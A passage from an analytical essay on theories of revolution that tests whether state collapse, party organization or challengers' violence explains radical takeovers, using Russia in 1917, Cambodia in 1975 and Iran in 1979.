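Here *p* is the citizen's estimate of the chance of success, *θᵢ* is the value the citizen places on a new government, *γ* is the share of that value that only participants receive, and *k* is the cost of taking part. A citizen who values a new government at 10, with *γ* at one half and *k* at 2, will join if *p* is at least 40%. If a run of attacks raises *p* from 30% to 45%, this citizen joins without disliking the government any more than before.

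When people see violence, they subtract the effort they expected the vanguard to make and treat the rest as evidence of public hostility. In a simulation where opinions and luck all vary equally, citizens give this evidence a weight of one-third and their earlier estimate two-thirds. A citizen who had estimated average hostility at 1 and sees violence that points to 2.5 therefore revises the estimate to 1.5. An uprising in this simulation needs 30% of the population. Nobody takes part until the unexpected violence reaches a critical level, and then participation jumps. A few more attacks can thus set off a revolt that looks spontaneous.

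A revolution can fail because nobody expects anyone else to join. Staying at home is then the sensible choice for everyone, and no amount of violence changes that, so a vanguard that understands this makes only a minimal effort. Bueno de Mesquita assumes that a society's culture and history determine whether people expect others to join, and that attacks cannot change those expectations. This is a strong assumption, and others, such as the political scientist Russell Hardin, have argued that a dramatic event can itself persuade people that everyone else is about to act.

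Violence can also backfire when it is weaker than people expected, because it suggests that the government has more supporters than they thought. An uprising may also begin but fall short of *T*, which is how Bueno de Mesquita interprets Russia's failed revolution of 1905. He agrees with Skocpol that the war had weakened the state by 1917, and adds that people's basic willingness to rise need not have changed since 1905. In this example the model supports Skocpol's view more than the view that challengers cause the collapse.

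On average, the signalling does not help the vanguard. Citizens allow for the effort they expect, so the violence is as likely to disappoint them as to impress them. The vanguard has to keep attacking anyway, because a lull would look like a loss of support. But in an extended version of the model, attacks also damage the state and lower *T*, which makes revolution more likely even when everyone expected the attacks. The strongest case that challengers cause the collapse therefore concerns campaigns that directly weaken the army and police, with any effect on public opinion being secondary.

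The model also casts doubt on some of the usual evidence that vanguards help cause revolutions. Violence is worth the effort only where people are prepared to rise, so active vanguards will appear mainly in countries that were already more likely to have a revolution. Vanguards and revolutions would therefore tend to occur together even if the vanguards contributed nothing. The Algerian nationalists' terrorist campaign, for example, came before a much larger war, but that sequence does not show how much the campaign contributed to the war.

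The political scientist Barbara Geddes raised a difficulty for structural theories too when she objected to Skocpol that foreign pressure often occurs without a revolution. Bueno de Mesquita replies that pressure may matter only in countries where people expect each other to revolt. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody can observe those expectations directly. He suggests using the vanguard's activity as a clue to them, and comparing periods or regions within one country.

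### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to three questions.

| Disputed point | The state must fail first | Organization decides | Challengers cause the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which came first, the collapse or the movement's strength? | The collapse | Either, but the winner's discipline came before its victory | The movement's strength |
| What separated the winner from its rivals? | Mostly how well it suited conditions after the collapse | Discipline, loyal recruits and control of other organizations | Its success in weakening the government or exposing its weakness |
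| Can a movement produce a collapse on purpose? | No; the causes are war, debt and quarrels within the elite | Not necessarily, but it can prepare to exploit one | Sometimes, though the result is hard to predict |

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. If soldiers deserted in large numbers while the movement was small, and did so as readily where it had no members as where it had many, the state failed first. If the army obeyed orders until the movement's campaign reached it, and the units that defected were the ones the movement had fought, infiltrated or bargained with, the challengers did much to cause the collapse. Charles Kurzman's evidence that Iran's movement grew while the army was intact supports this second view. Even then, the movement may not have caused the defections, because organizers go where soldiers are already unhappy. Comparing the same units before and after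 organizers arrived is therefore more informative than comparing units they chose with units they ignored.

Testing whether organization decides who takes power requires comparing rivals within the same collapse. A smaller party's victory over a larger one would support this view if the smaller party's members were already better at carrying out instructions before it won. Inferring their discipline from the victory itself would be circular. Split votes, unpaid dues and local branches that ignored the leadership would be evidence of weak discipline. A quarrelsome party's victory over a disciplined one would count against the view, as would a victory that depended mainly on a foreign state's money, arms, troops or sanctuary.

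It is harder to establish whether anyone can produce a collapse on purpose, because a movement may cause one without knowing how. According to Kuran, in the spring of 1978 Khomeini publicly predicted the monarchy's fall but told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Evidence that a movement caused a collapse deliberately would be an earlier plan to break the army's obedience, followed by defections in the places where the movement carried out that plan.

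Steady agitation may not be the best way to produce a cascade either. Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr modelled societies in which grievances occasionally jump sharply, and found that one large, sudden increase brings people out to protest far more effectively than a series of small increases that leaves them equally aggrieved. A massacre or a sudden rise in the price of bread could thus achieve what years of organizing had not, and both usually result from government decisions.

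## Russia 1917: the army dissolved before the Bolsheviks were strong

Bread was scarce in Petrograd in February 1917, and wages were falling behind prices. Strikes and demonstrations began on February 23. (Dates for 1917 in this section follow the Russian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one.) Within a week the tsar had lost control of the city's garrison. The Bolsheviks, who then had at most about two thousand members in the city, took it over eight months later.

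### How the garrison stopped obeying

Russia mobilized some 15 million men for the First World War, and perhaps two million of them died. The historian Alexander Rabinowitch explains in *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power* that the Guards regiments in Petrograd, the capital, had once been specially trained units, but had lost most of their trained men in East Prussia and Galicia. By 1917 the barracks held swollen reserve battalions meant to train replacements for the front. Many of the men had come back from the front wounded and did not want to return. Between 215,000 and 300,000 soldiers lived in and around the city.

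These units began to join the crowds on February 26 and 27. Christopher Read (2014), in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, asks why a regime that had fought off almost the whole of society in 1905 fell after a few days of trouble in one city. Early accounts treat the mutiny as a sufficient explanation, but part of the answer is that the generals had also given up on the tsar. Six of the seven front commanders telegraphed Nicholas II to demand his abdication, hoping that his departure would revive the war effort, and he abdicated on March 2. The generals wanted to fight the war better, while the Petrograd recruits did not want to fight it at all.

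The Provisional Government inherited those recruits. Under the Petrograd Soviet's *Order No. I* (1917), which a crowd of soldiers drafted with some Bolshevik help, soldiers still had to keep strict discipline on duty, but they were to obey the new authorities' military commission only when its orders did not conflict with the Soviet's. The government also promised not to disarm the units that had joined the revolution or move them out of Petrograd. Leon Trotsky, who joined the Bolsheviks that summer, later called this promise the formal beginning of a divided command.

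Historians often call this arrangement "dual power", but Read objects that the Soviet recognized the Provisional Government and saw itself as a pressure group, not a rival. That fairly describes what the Soviet's leaders wanted, but the soldiers behaved as if the Soviet were in charge. In April several regiments joined protests against the government's foreign policy. General Lavr Kornilov, who commanded the district, ordered them back to barracks, and they ignored him until the Soviet's executive committee told them to go. State breakdown had therefore reached the capital by April at the latest.

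The front held together longer, and the high command hoped an offensive would restore discipline. Soldiers' committees were willing to defend Russia but opposed attacking, and the offensive that began on June 18 ended in a German breakthrough.

It also set off the July Days. On July 3 the First Machine Gun Regiment, which had new orders to send men to the front, rose to overthrow the government and force the Soviet to take power. Members of the Bolshevik Military Organization, the party's branch for soldiers, helped organize the rising, and thousands of workers and sailors joined in. The party's Central Committee had not wanted the rising and agreed to lead it only after it had begun. At its height, hardly any soldiers would defend the government. Then officials released evidence purporting to show that Lenin was a German agent, and news arrived that loyal troops were coming from the front.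 Regiments that had stayed neutral went to the government's aid, and Lenin fled to Finland.

Alexander Kerensky, who now became prime minister, approved a plan to remove 100,000 unreliable men from the garrison. Commanders at the front did not want these men, and he carried out only part of the plan. The government also never brought the arrested Bolsheviks to trial.

In late August Kornilov, the commander-in-chief, moved troops towards Petrograd. It is still unclear how far he believed Kerensky had agreed to this. Kerensky turned to the Soviet for help, released Bolshevik prisoners and allowed their supporters to have weapons. A delegation persuaded Kornilov's soldiers not to advance. Officers lost their remaining authority. Kerensky lost his too, because soldiers knew he had been negotiating with Kornilov about capital punishment and curbs on their committees, while right-wing officers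 hated him for betraying Kornilov. By September almost no one who was armed had a reason to defend the government.

### Taking Petrograd

The last crisis was again about sending soldiers to the front. In early October Kerensky ordered much of the garrison to prepare to leave, officially because the Germans were threatening Petrograd. The regiments refused and declared for the Soviet. A member of the Mensheviks, the more moderate Marxist party, proposed that the Soviet form a committee on the city's defence. The Bolsheviks, who now had a majority in the Soviet, turned this committee into the Military Revolutionary Committee.

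From October 20 the committee sent its commissars to the regiments and arms depots. It then got nearly the whole garrison to agree that no order was valid without its countersignature. Trotsky thought this had "three-fourths, if not nine-tenths, settled" the outcome before the uprising began. When Kerensky closed two Bolshevik newspapers on October 24, the committee's forces took the telephone exchange, the railway stations, the state bank and the bridges. On the night of October 25 they arrested the ministers in the Winter Palace.

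The operation needed few people. *October Revolution*, an entry in the online St Petersburg encyclopedia encspb.ru, gives figures of about 150,000 for the garrison and about 7,000 for the government's cadets from the military schools. A companion entry counts 30,000 to 40,000 Red Guards, the workers' militia, about half of them armed and trained. Common estimates put the number of active participants, including soldiers and sailors, at around 25,000 to 30,000. So perhaps five soldiers stayed in barracks for every person who took an active part. Most regiments had pledged support to the Soviet, so these soldiers were more neutral in behaviour than in opinion.

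### How small the party was

Party records for 1917 are poor, and Soviet writers had a motive to inflate the figures. *Russian Social Democratic Labour Party (Bolshevik) as a Means of Social Mobility* (Shishkin, 2016) compares those that were published.

| 1917 | Published estimates of Bolshevik membership | Figure Shishkin prefers |
|---|---|---|
| February | 10,000–45,000 | 15,200 at most |
| Late April | 40,000–100,000 | 70,000 |
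| Late July | 177,000–240,000 | 177,000 |
| Late October | 350,000–400,000 | 350,000 |

Even the last figure may be too high. In the 1920s the party's statisticians put membership in January 1918 at only 115,000, perhaps because they left out people who had signed up amid the excitement and then disappeared. Some local branches also still included both Bolsheviks and Mensheviks.

On any of these estimates the party was small in February. It was still small among the soldiers in mid-May, several weeks after the troops had ignored Kornilov. Its Military Organization then had well over a thousand members in Petrograd, where the garrison had numbered at least 215,000 in February. By October the party was no longer small compared with other parties. *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?*, on the popular history site History Hit, puts membership that summer at a million for the peasant-based Socialist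 Revolutionaries and 240,000 for the Bolsheviks. Shishkin thinks the Bolsheviks had overtaken every other party by late October, as their rivals fell into crisis. They were still only about one in 500 of the population, and Read says that people across nine-tenths of the country hardly knew of them as late as the Kornilov affair.

Most of the Bolsheviks' growth therefore came after the army had begun to dissolve, when joining carried little risk. Joining was riskier after the July Days, when the government arrested Bolsheviks, but Shishkin finds that the persecution won them sympathy and did not stop people from joining.

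### The same parties in 1905

In the failed revolution of 1905, workers in the capital formed a soviet, peasants attacked estates and a general strike in October stopped the railways. Some soldiers and sailors mutinied, most famously on the battleship *Potemkin*. But the capital's garrison stayed loyal, and in December the government could send one of its Guards regiments to Moscow to crush an armed uprising there.

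Skocpol attributes the monarchy's survival in 1905 and its fall in 1917 to differences between the two wars. The war with Japan in 1904–05 was far away, used a limited part of the army and ended soon after Russia had clearly lost. The tsar bought time with a manifesto promising liberal reforms, much of which he later took back, while peace freed troops in the Far East to return to European Russia. In 1917 he could not make peace, because Russia depended on Western loans, was fighting alongside its creditors and had the enemy on its own territory. The war had also used up the kind of regiment that had saved the monarchy twelve years earlier.

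Membership figures also suggest that the army's obedience mattered more than the party's size. According to figures collected by the Marxist writer Tony Cliff, the Bolsheviks claimed 737 members in St Petersburg in 1905 and about 46,000 nationally in 1907. The national figure is roughly three times Shishkin's figure for February 1917, when the monarchy fell and the Bolsheviks were within months of power. The larger party had achieved nothing against an army that obeyed. Membership in 1907 is not a fair measure of what the party could have done at the height of the crisis two years before. The comparison is also imperfect because the manifesto of 1905 drew some liberals away from the revolution, and Nicholas made no such offer in time in 1917.

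### Why the Bolsheviks won and the Socialist Revolutionaries did not

The Socialist Revolutionaries were more popular than the Bolsheviks, winning about 40% of the vote to the Bolsheviks' roughly 24% in the Constituent Assembly elections that began on November 12. But the Bolsheviks won nearly half the vote in Petrograd and Moscow, and majorities among soldiers on the northern and western fronts, the closest to the two cities. Supporters in the Petrograd barracks were much more useful for seizing power in October than supporters in distant villages.

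The Socialist Revolutionaries and Mensheviks led the Petrograd Soviet until the end of August but refused to take power themselves, even when the crowds of the July Days tried to make them. They had joined the Provisional Government in May because they feared that breaking with it would lead to civil war and a German occupation. This tied them to a war that their supporters wanted to end and to a government that kept postponing land reform. Lenin had told his party in April to give the government no support, which left the Bolsheviks as its only consistent critics among the main parties. They promised immediate peace and the transfer of the landlords' land to the peasants. They had wanted to nationalize the land, but accepted that peasants would seize it.

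After the Kornilov affair, this position won the Bolsheviks a majority in the Petrograd Soviet on August 31 and in the Moscow Soviet on September 5. The left wing of the Socialist Revolutionaries also moved towards them, so the November election results make the Bolsheviks' opponents look more united than they were.

None of this required an unusually disciplined party. In Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017), Rabinowitch says he set out to test two accounts: Soviet historians credited a popular rising under a disciplined vanguard, while many Western historians saw a coup by a small, authoritarian group. In the preface to a book from the University of Pittsburgh Press (2026), he recalls finding that the party continued to tolerate open disagreement and respond to changes in the public mood, and he came to think that both helped it win. This contradicted his initial suspicion that the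 party lost in July because it was loose and divided, and won in October because it had become more disciplined. The historian Steve Smith, in *Year One in Petrograd*, contrasts Rabinowitch's finding with the idea of the party as an "organizational weapon", Selznick's phrase.

The best illustration is how the Central Committee treated Lenin, its own leader. In two letters from Finland in mid-September, he told it to surround the theatre where a national political conference was meeting, seize the telephone exchange and arrest the government. The committee voted to keep only one copy of each letter and to prevent any move onto the streets. Rabinowitch thinks a rising then might have been disastrous. On October 10 Lenin, who had returned in secret, won a vote for an armed uprising, but little happened. At a meeting five days later, only eight of nineteen district representatives said people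 in their area were ready to fight. Some reported apathy, and one reported drunkenness among Bolsheviks.

The entry rules also failed to keep out the half-committed, because branches mostly ignored the requirement that new members have two recommendations. That October, party workers in one Petrograd district who considered themselves the best in the area admitted they could not explain how they differed from the Socialist Revolutionaries.

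However, Rabinowitch also wrote, in an introduction quoted by the blog Resolute Reader (2025), that the Bolsheviks were more united than any of their main rivals and that this was a key factor in their effectiveness. All the main parties set up military branches, but only the Bolsheviks worked seriously among the garrison's troops. They had cells down to company level and a soldiers' newspaper that reached a circulation of 50,000, half of it in Petrograd. This work put them in contact with the soldiers whose inaction they would need.

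The Soviet had more popular authority than the Bolshevik party. One district organizer reported in October that people would come out against the government if the Soviet asked them to, but that few would do so for the party. Trotsky and others therefore wanted to act through the Soviet and to present each step as self-defence. The Bolsheviks chose a young Left Socialist Revolutionary as the first chairman of the Military Revolutionary Committee so that the committee would not look like a party organ. Selznick's account of how Bolsheviks gain control of other bodies fits this well, even if his picture of the party itself does not.

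The effect of Lenin's insistence is harder to assess. It pulled a reluctant leadership towards removing the government, but the method that worked was not his, and Kerensky made the first open move on October 24. A national Congress of Soviets was due to meet the next day and would probably have declared for a socialist government anyway, perhaps a coalition. The historian Robert Daniels argues, persuasively in Rabinowitch's view, that the uprising caused the final break with the moderate socialists and so allowed Lenin to form an all-Bolshevik government. If so, Lenin affected who replaced Kerensky more than whether Kerensky fell.

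### Keeping power

Holding the country took far more organization than capturing Petrograd. The garrison was of little use because soldiers who would not fight for Kerensky were also reluctant to fight for Lenin. The Red Guards and the sailors of the Baltic Fleet proved more reliable. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks closed the Constituent Assembly after a single sitting. By the summer they were fighting a civil war against armies led by experienced officers.

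The Bolsheviks' members could not fill the posts this created. Party membership in Petrograd fell from 30,000 in February 1918 to about 6,000 that September, according to Workers' Liberty's *Party degeneration* (2018). Some members had gone to fight or to run the administration elsewhere, and others had left to escape hunger and disease.

The Bolsheviks used the old regime's officials and officers. Civil servants went on strike after the takeover, but most eventually returned to work, and in some of the new ministries they made up half the staff or more. The Red Army began in January 1918 as a volunteer force and turned to conscription within months. Trotsky, who ran it, drafted nearly 50,000 of the tsar's former officers during the civil war. Many did not want to serve, so he assigned political commissars to watch them and threatened to arrest the families of those who changed sides. The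 army had around three million men by the end of 1919, though huge numbers deserted.

Skilled people were available, but the party had to supply the supervision. Longstanding Bolsheviks held nearly all the senior positions in the first two years, and a commissar who knew little about artillery could still report an officer who was planning to defect. A shortage of trusted cadres came much closer to being the party's main constraint in 1919 than in October 1917. But the party built most of this apparatus after it took power, so the apparatus cannot explain the seizure of power.

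### Who broke the army, and who used it

The garrison stopped obeying the tsar without Bolshevik organizers, as the conduct of individual regiments shows most clearly. The Volynskii, Litovskii and Preobrazhenskii Guards were among the first to mutiny in February, but they were not Bolshevik strongholds, and in July they refused the party's call to take to the streets. The units that answered the call were mostly those where the party's Military Organization had been most active, so Bolshevik organizers could influence which soldiers joined a Bolshevik rising.

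The Bolsheviks did more to deepen the army's collapse than to start it. Governments sometimes regain control of an army, and Kerensky's had a chance in July, when some regiments came to its rescue. Bolshevik agitation against discipline and transfers made recovery harder. But the high command's decisions probably did more damage. The June offensive and the Kornilov affair both turned soldiers against the government, and the Bolsheviks had planned neither.

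July and October were also, in effect, two attempts by the same movement in the same city, less than four months apart. The July attempt failed once a few regiments and some troops from the front were prepared to act for the government, while the October attempt succeeded when almost none were. The party had also grown by October and acted more carefully, but Rabinowitch doubts that it could have won even then against a few well-armed and disciplined units.

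The Bolsheviks' advantages over the other parties competing for power after February were their refusal to join the government, their promises of peace and land, and their work in the barracks. A party with ten times as many organizers but the Socialist Revolutionaries' policy on the war would probably have lost the soldiers' support, as the Socialist Revolutionaries did. But the Bolsheviks might not have managed with far fewer organizers than they had, because somebody had to persuade a garrison hostile to Kerensky to take orders from the Military Revolutionary Committee.

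## Cambodia 1975: a war and two sponsors

Cambodia's communists had at most a few thousand fighters in early 1970, and five years later they governed the country. Their party, the Communist Party of Kampuchea, dated its armed struggle from January 17, 1968. The party's own version of its early growth appears in *Closing Order* (You and Lemonde, 2010), written by investigating judges at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia, the UN-backed tribunal for surviving Khmer Rouge leaders. The party claimed that by 1969 it had companies of soldiers in some areas and only platoons, squads and teams in others. A company is roughly a hundred people, so even the party described a scattered force.

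Outside estimates of Khmer Rouge strength vary. *Making More Enemies than We Kill?* (Owen and Kiernan, 2015) gives "possibly one thousand guerrillas" for 1969, while the same writers' earlier *Roots of U.S. Troubles in Afghanistan* (2010) gives fewer than 10,000. Both articles put the force at over 200,000 troops and militia by 1973. Militia members mostly guarded their own villages, and common estimates of the regular army in 1975 are nearer 60,000. No comparably firm figures exist for party membership. According to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *Khmer Rouge History*, the party kept its existence secret until 1977.

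### The coup and the Vietnamese army

Until 1970 Prince Norodom Sihanouk kept Cambodia officially neutral in the Vietnam War while letting Vietnamese communists use its border regions. Quillette's *Kissinger and Cambodia* (2023) traces reports of a secret bargain back to 1954, under which Hanoi's people could operate on Cambodian soil if they stayed out of Cambodian politics. The historians David Chandler and Philip Short think Sihanouk had no good alternative. According to *The Khmer Republic at War and the Final Collapse* (Sak Sutsakhan, 1980), the Vietnamese had about 50,000 men in Cambodia by 1969. The whole Cambodian army then had fewer than 35,000, who spent much of their time building roads and dams. Sak Sutsakhan was a general who became the last head of state of the Khmer Republic, as Lon Nol's government called the country from October 1970.

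The coup of March 18, 1970 ended the bargain. Lon Nol's government told the Vietnamese to leave. They attacked on March 29 and by early May had practically occupied the provinces along the South Vietnamese border. Sihanouk, who was abroad during the coup, settled in Beijing and formed a front and a government in exile with the Cambodian communists he had been hunting two years before. Many peasants revered him, and he called on them to fight Lon Nol.

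The Khmer Rouge thus gained a popular figurehead, an experienced foreign army and a supplier. At a summit that April, the allies planned a Cambodian force of 50,000 regulars with Chinese equipment. Vietnamese instructors taught recruits at training centres, then placed them in Vietnamese units to learn by fighting. When the Vietnamese command judged a Cambodian unit competent, it let the unit operate on its own.

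The Vietnamese did most of the early fighting. In late 1971 Lon Nol sent many of his best troops up a main road in an operation called Chenla II, and North Vietnamese soldiers inflicted devastating losses on the column. According to HistoryNet, his army was still recovering in 1972, while the Khmer Rouge were building up their strength. Most of the Vietnamese had left by the end of that year, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Khmer Rouge Gain Strength*, and the Khmer Rouge then relied mainly on China for weapons.

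### An army partly on paper

Lon Nol's army grew from 35,000 men to 110,000 by June 1970. Students and teachers volunteered in large numbers and rode to the front in requisitioned trucks after a few weeks' training. People called them "24-hour soldiers". Commanders also created units by splitting existing ones in two and filling the gaps with recruits. Sak Sutsakhan recalls that the enemy could wipe out such a unit in its first battle. Lon Nol still asked the Americans in 1971 to support an eventual force of 600,000.

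Many of the soldiers on the payroll did not exist. An officer could keep the pay of men who had died, deserted or never enlisted, so he had a reason not to report losses. At the end of 1972 the Republic's information minister admitted there might be as many as 100,000 "phantom" soldiers. That December the high command set a ceiling of 250,000 troops for the following year, so perhaps a third or more of the army did not exist. Headquarters could not know how much of the front a battalion could hold, and the real soldiers often went without pay or enough rice. During a food shortage in September 1972, troops joined in looting rice in the capital.

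Civilian administration was not much better. Lon Nol's mobilization law grouped houses in tens and made each group's chief responsible for defence, intelligence, refugees and food. Sak Sutsakhan says neither the officials who ran the scheme nor those who had to carry it out ever fully understood it.

### Did bombing recruit for the Khmer Rouge?

American aircraft began bombing Cambodia in 1965, and B-52 heavy bombers joined them in 1969. *Bombs Over Cambodia* (Owen and Kiernan 2006) argued that the bombing drove ordinary Cambodians to the Khmer Rouge, a movement that had seemed unlikely to succeed. The historian Ben Kiernan, who interviewed survivors in 1979–81, found that Khmer Rouge recruiters used the damage in their propaganda.

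The 2006 article put the total at 2.7 million tons of bombs. Kiernan and Taylor Owen withdrew that figure in 2010, after the anthropologist Holly High found that every weight in one Pentagon database had an extra zero. Their corrected figure of about 500,000 tons is still three times what the United States dropped on Japan in the Second World War. The correction therefore doesn't refute the argument about recruitment, but it does undermine the article's inference that the bombing must have killed more than the 50,000 to 150,000 people Kiernan had earlier estimated.

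The timing is more of a problem. The table shows Owen and Kiernan's count of bombed sites alongside Sak Sutsakhan's estimates of how many Cambodians fought for the coalition.

| Year | Sites bombed | Cambodian fighters against Lon Nol |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 37,426 | 12,000–15,000 (end of year) |
| 1971 | 25,052 | 18,000–25,000 (November) |
| 1972 | 17,293 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 1973, to August | 33,945 | No estimate |

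Between 1970 and 1972 the number of bombed sites fell by more than half, while the number of fighters nearly tripled. The bombing may still have contributed to recruitment, since people may join up long after an attack, and a count of sites doesn't show how many bombs fell on each. But Sihanouk's appeal and the Vietnamese training centres explain the growth in those years at least as well. According to Kiernan's *Roots of Genocide*, nearly half the tonnage fell in the last six months of the bombing, by which time the movement already had an army.

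Cambodians also disagree about the bombing. The Cambodia Daily quoted the information minister, Khieu Kanharith, as saying that it had encouraged rural people to join the Khmer Rouge, while Dien Del, a former general of the Republic, defended it. Neither man was neutral, since the minister's government included former Khmer Rouge and the general's army had depended on the bombers.

A better test would compare bombed villages with similar villages that were not bombed. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, did this for South Vietnam. It tracked control of the smallest population units over time and found that bombing shifted control towards the insurgents. Bombing probably had a similar effect in Cambodia, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

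In the short run, the bombing also worked as the Americans intended. Tufts University's *Cambodia* concludes that the 1973 campaign delayed the fall of Phnom Penh but strengthened the movement's hard-liners and helped it recruit. Chandler also thought the campaign broke the encirclement of the capital that year.

### Twenty months without the bombers

The bombing stopped on August 15, 1973, after Congress cut off its funding. The Republic lasted another twenty months, though most observers had expected it to collapse at once. The Afghan republic, by contrast, fell in 2021 before the last American troops had left. Lon Nol's small air force flew up to 80 sorties a day and saved the town of Kampot by flying in three brigades when the Khmer Rouge already held part of the town.

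American military aid to the Republic rose from $131 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 1973 to $414 million in the next, 87% of which went on ammunition, then fell to $254 million in fiscal 1975. While aid was rising, Congress restricted American personnel more than funding. It had banned American advisers from the Cambodian army in 1971 and capped official American staff in the country at 200 in 1972, so few outsiders could check whether the soldiers on the army's lists were real.

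By mid-1974 the Khmer Rouge had cut Phnom Penh off from the provincial capitals, and the government's garrisons could no longer help one another. The city depended on convoys that came up the Mekong River from South Vietnam. In January 1975 the Khmer Rouge attacked government positions along the Mekong and mined the river, which stopped the convoys. From February 16 American cargo planes flew in rice, fuel and ammunition while the Khmer Rouge shelled the airport daily.

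Neak Luong, the government's main base on the lower Mekong, fell on April 1. Lon Nol left the country the same day because his colleagues and several Asian governments hoped peace talks would be easier without him. The American embassy staff flew out on April 12, supply flights stopped two days later, and the airport fell on April 15. Sihanouk's side rejected the government's last offer to hand over power in return for a ceasefire. Khmer Rouge troops took Phnom Penh on April 17.

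When Sak Sutsakhan took command in March 1975, he compared the Republic to a sick man whom medicine could probably no longer help. Later in his book, he suggests that even $50 million in additional aid might have turned the battle. His first opinion is more convincing, because money could not reopen the Mekong or replace the reserves he had already used up.

Cambodia counts against the claim that an army must dissolve before radicals can defeat the state. Some of the Republic's soldiers defected. On April 14 a government pilot bombed the general staff's headquarters, killing seven people, and at one air base officers arrested members of the fleeing government. But by Sak Sutsakhan's account, the capital's defenders fought until they ran out of ammunition, and troops in two provincial towns were still loyal after Phnom Penh had fallen. He was writing about his own men and may flatter them,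 but an army that had stopped obeying orders could not have held out for so long.

The claim better fits 1970, when the government lost control of whole provinces while the Khmer Rouge were still weak. But a foreign army caused that loss, and the Khmer Rouge did much of the later damage themselves. Before the coup, without a sponsor fighting beside them, they had made little progress against Sihanouk's small and badly equipped army.

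### How the party took over its own coalition

The Khmer Rouge fought alongside two groups that could have displaced them: Sihanouk's supporters, known as the Khmer Rumdo, and Cambodian communists who had gone to North Vietnam after the 1954 peace agreement. Sak Sutsakhan puts the number who went at more than 3,000 in one place and about 5,000 in another. Perhaps a thousand of them came back to fight after the coup. They had the best training, and he reports that they looked down on communists who had stayed in Cambodia.

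The party gave Sihanouk's people titles but kept military command for itself. Sihanouk was head of state and his adviser Penn Nouth was prime minister, but the military leaders were party men, including Saloth Sar, later known as Pol Pot, and Nuon Chea, who ran the army's political work. Few of Sihanouk's supporters held lower posts either, so a villager who joined up for the prince would probably take orders from a communist. Selznick described Bolshevik-type parties gaining control of unions in much the same way.

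This work began early. Owen and Kiernan cite a September 1970 American intelligence report on 66 supposed training camps that Lon Nol's army wanted bombed. Many were just political meetings in village halls and pagodas.

The returnees from Hanoi were useful as instructors and officers while the party's own units were learning to fight. As those units became able to manage alone, the party removed the returnees from their posts and secretly killed most of them. This became easier when the Vietnamese troops who had protected the returnees left. Tufts University also describes armed clashes between the allies. Earlier in the war, rival factions circulated their own leaflets, but by 1974–75 Sak Sutsakhan saw only a single line of propaganda.

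Secrecy helped the Khmer Rouge. Sak Sutsakhan had access to the Republic's intelligence, yet he classed Khieu Samphan, the coalition's defence minister, as the leader of a moderate group. Khieu Samphan later became head of state under Pol Pot, and the tribunal convicted him of genocide.

The contest inside the coalition is stronger evidence for the importance of organization than the victory over Lon Nol is, because all the factions faced the same enemy and the same war. Sihanouk was far more popular than the party, and the returnees had better training and a powerful patron, yet the party beat both because its members controlled the villages and the army units. It was also lucky that Hanoi withdrew most of its troops for reasons of its own. Even so, a Cambodian party with fewer or less obedient cadres might well have helped to defeat Lon Nol and then lost power to its allies.

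Those cadres were too few to run the country normally. The Bolsheviks had filled the gap with the tsar's officials and officers, but the Khmer Rouge killed many of the Khmer Republic's. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) treats former Republic officials as one of the groups the regime targeted. The new rulers also emptied Phnom Penh within days of taking it. One common explanation is that they had too few trusted people to control a hostile city crowded with refugees.

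## Iran 1979: a mass movement against an intact army

Of the five takeovers, Iran's is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that a state must fail before radicals can replace it. Cambodia's republic fell after five years of civil war, and Russia's monarchy fell after two and a half years of fighting Germany. Iran had not lost a war, and its government had oil money, a powerful ally and a large, obedient army. That army was still largely intact when millions of people were demanding the Shah's removal.

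### The state in 1977

Oil revenue had paid for a rapid military expansion. Eisenstadt, in *Iran's Islamic Revolution*, counts 413,000 men in the armed forces in 1978, 285,000 of them in the army, with 1,870 tanks and 459 combat aircraft. Only Israel had more modern forces in the region. Officers received good salaries, subsidized housing and free schooling for their children, while the secret police, SAVAK, and other agencies watched anyone who could make important decisions. The government had also survived serious unrest in 1962–63, when Khomeini was already a prominent opponent, so officials had some reason to think it could do so again.

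An economic downturn in the mid-1970s had cut real incomes, educated people had no say in politics, and the Shah's reforms threatened the clergy's income and influence. But Iran had got through a recession in 1975–76 without a revolution, and other countries had oil booms without one. Charles Kurzman's 2004 book on the revolution, which Yee (2010) reviews in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, concludes that economic data from early 1978 would probably not have led anyone to expect a revolution.

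### From Qom to the December marches

On January 7, 1978, a government newspaper published an attack on Khomeini. Two days later police shot at seminary students protesting in Qom, killing six. Shi'a Muslims hold a ceremony forty days after a death, and on the fortieth day a crowd in Tabriz overwhelmed the police. The government sent in the army, which had not faced domestic unrest since 1963 and had no proper equipment for controlling crowds. The army killed six people and wounded more than a hundred. Their deaths led to more ceremonies forty days later, and the cycle continued into the spring.

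Such public mourning was less traditional than it looked. Endeavors (2008), a University of North Carolina magazine, reports that Kurzman found it had been reserved for prominent people until radicals extended it to ordinary ones.

The crowds grew much larger in August, after a cinema fire in Abadan killed several hundred people and many Iranians blamed the government. The Shah declared martial law on September 7, and the next day, known as "Black Friday", troops fired on demonstrators in Tehran's Jaleh Square. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* says officials acknowledged about 88 deaths, including some police, while opposition leaders said thousands had died and most Iranians believed them. Eisenstadt puts the deaths in the hundreds. The Shah and the press then criticized the army for its harshness, which hurt its morale.

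Strikes spread across the country that autumn and shut down much of the oil industry. In early November the Shah appointed a military government, but he also made an apologetic speech and promised reforms. Soldiers forced strikers back to work in oilfields, power stations and customs offices, but only for a time, because the army could not be everywhere at once.

Kurzman estimates that more than 10% of the country marched against the Shah on December 10 and 11, two holy days in a month of religious mourning. He says revolutions hardly ever involve even 1% of a population. Iran had about 36 million people, so his estimate implies at least 3.6 million marchers, or a dozen for every soldier in the army. Some estimates run as high as nine million. Nobody could count crowds in dozens of cities at once, but even half of Kurzman's figure would be more than five times the 1% that he says revolutions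 hardly ever reach.

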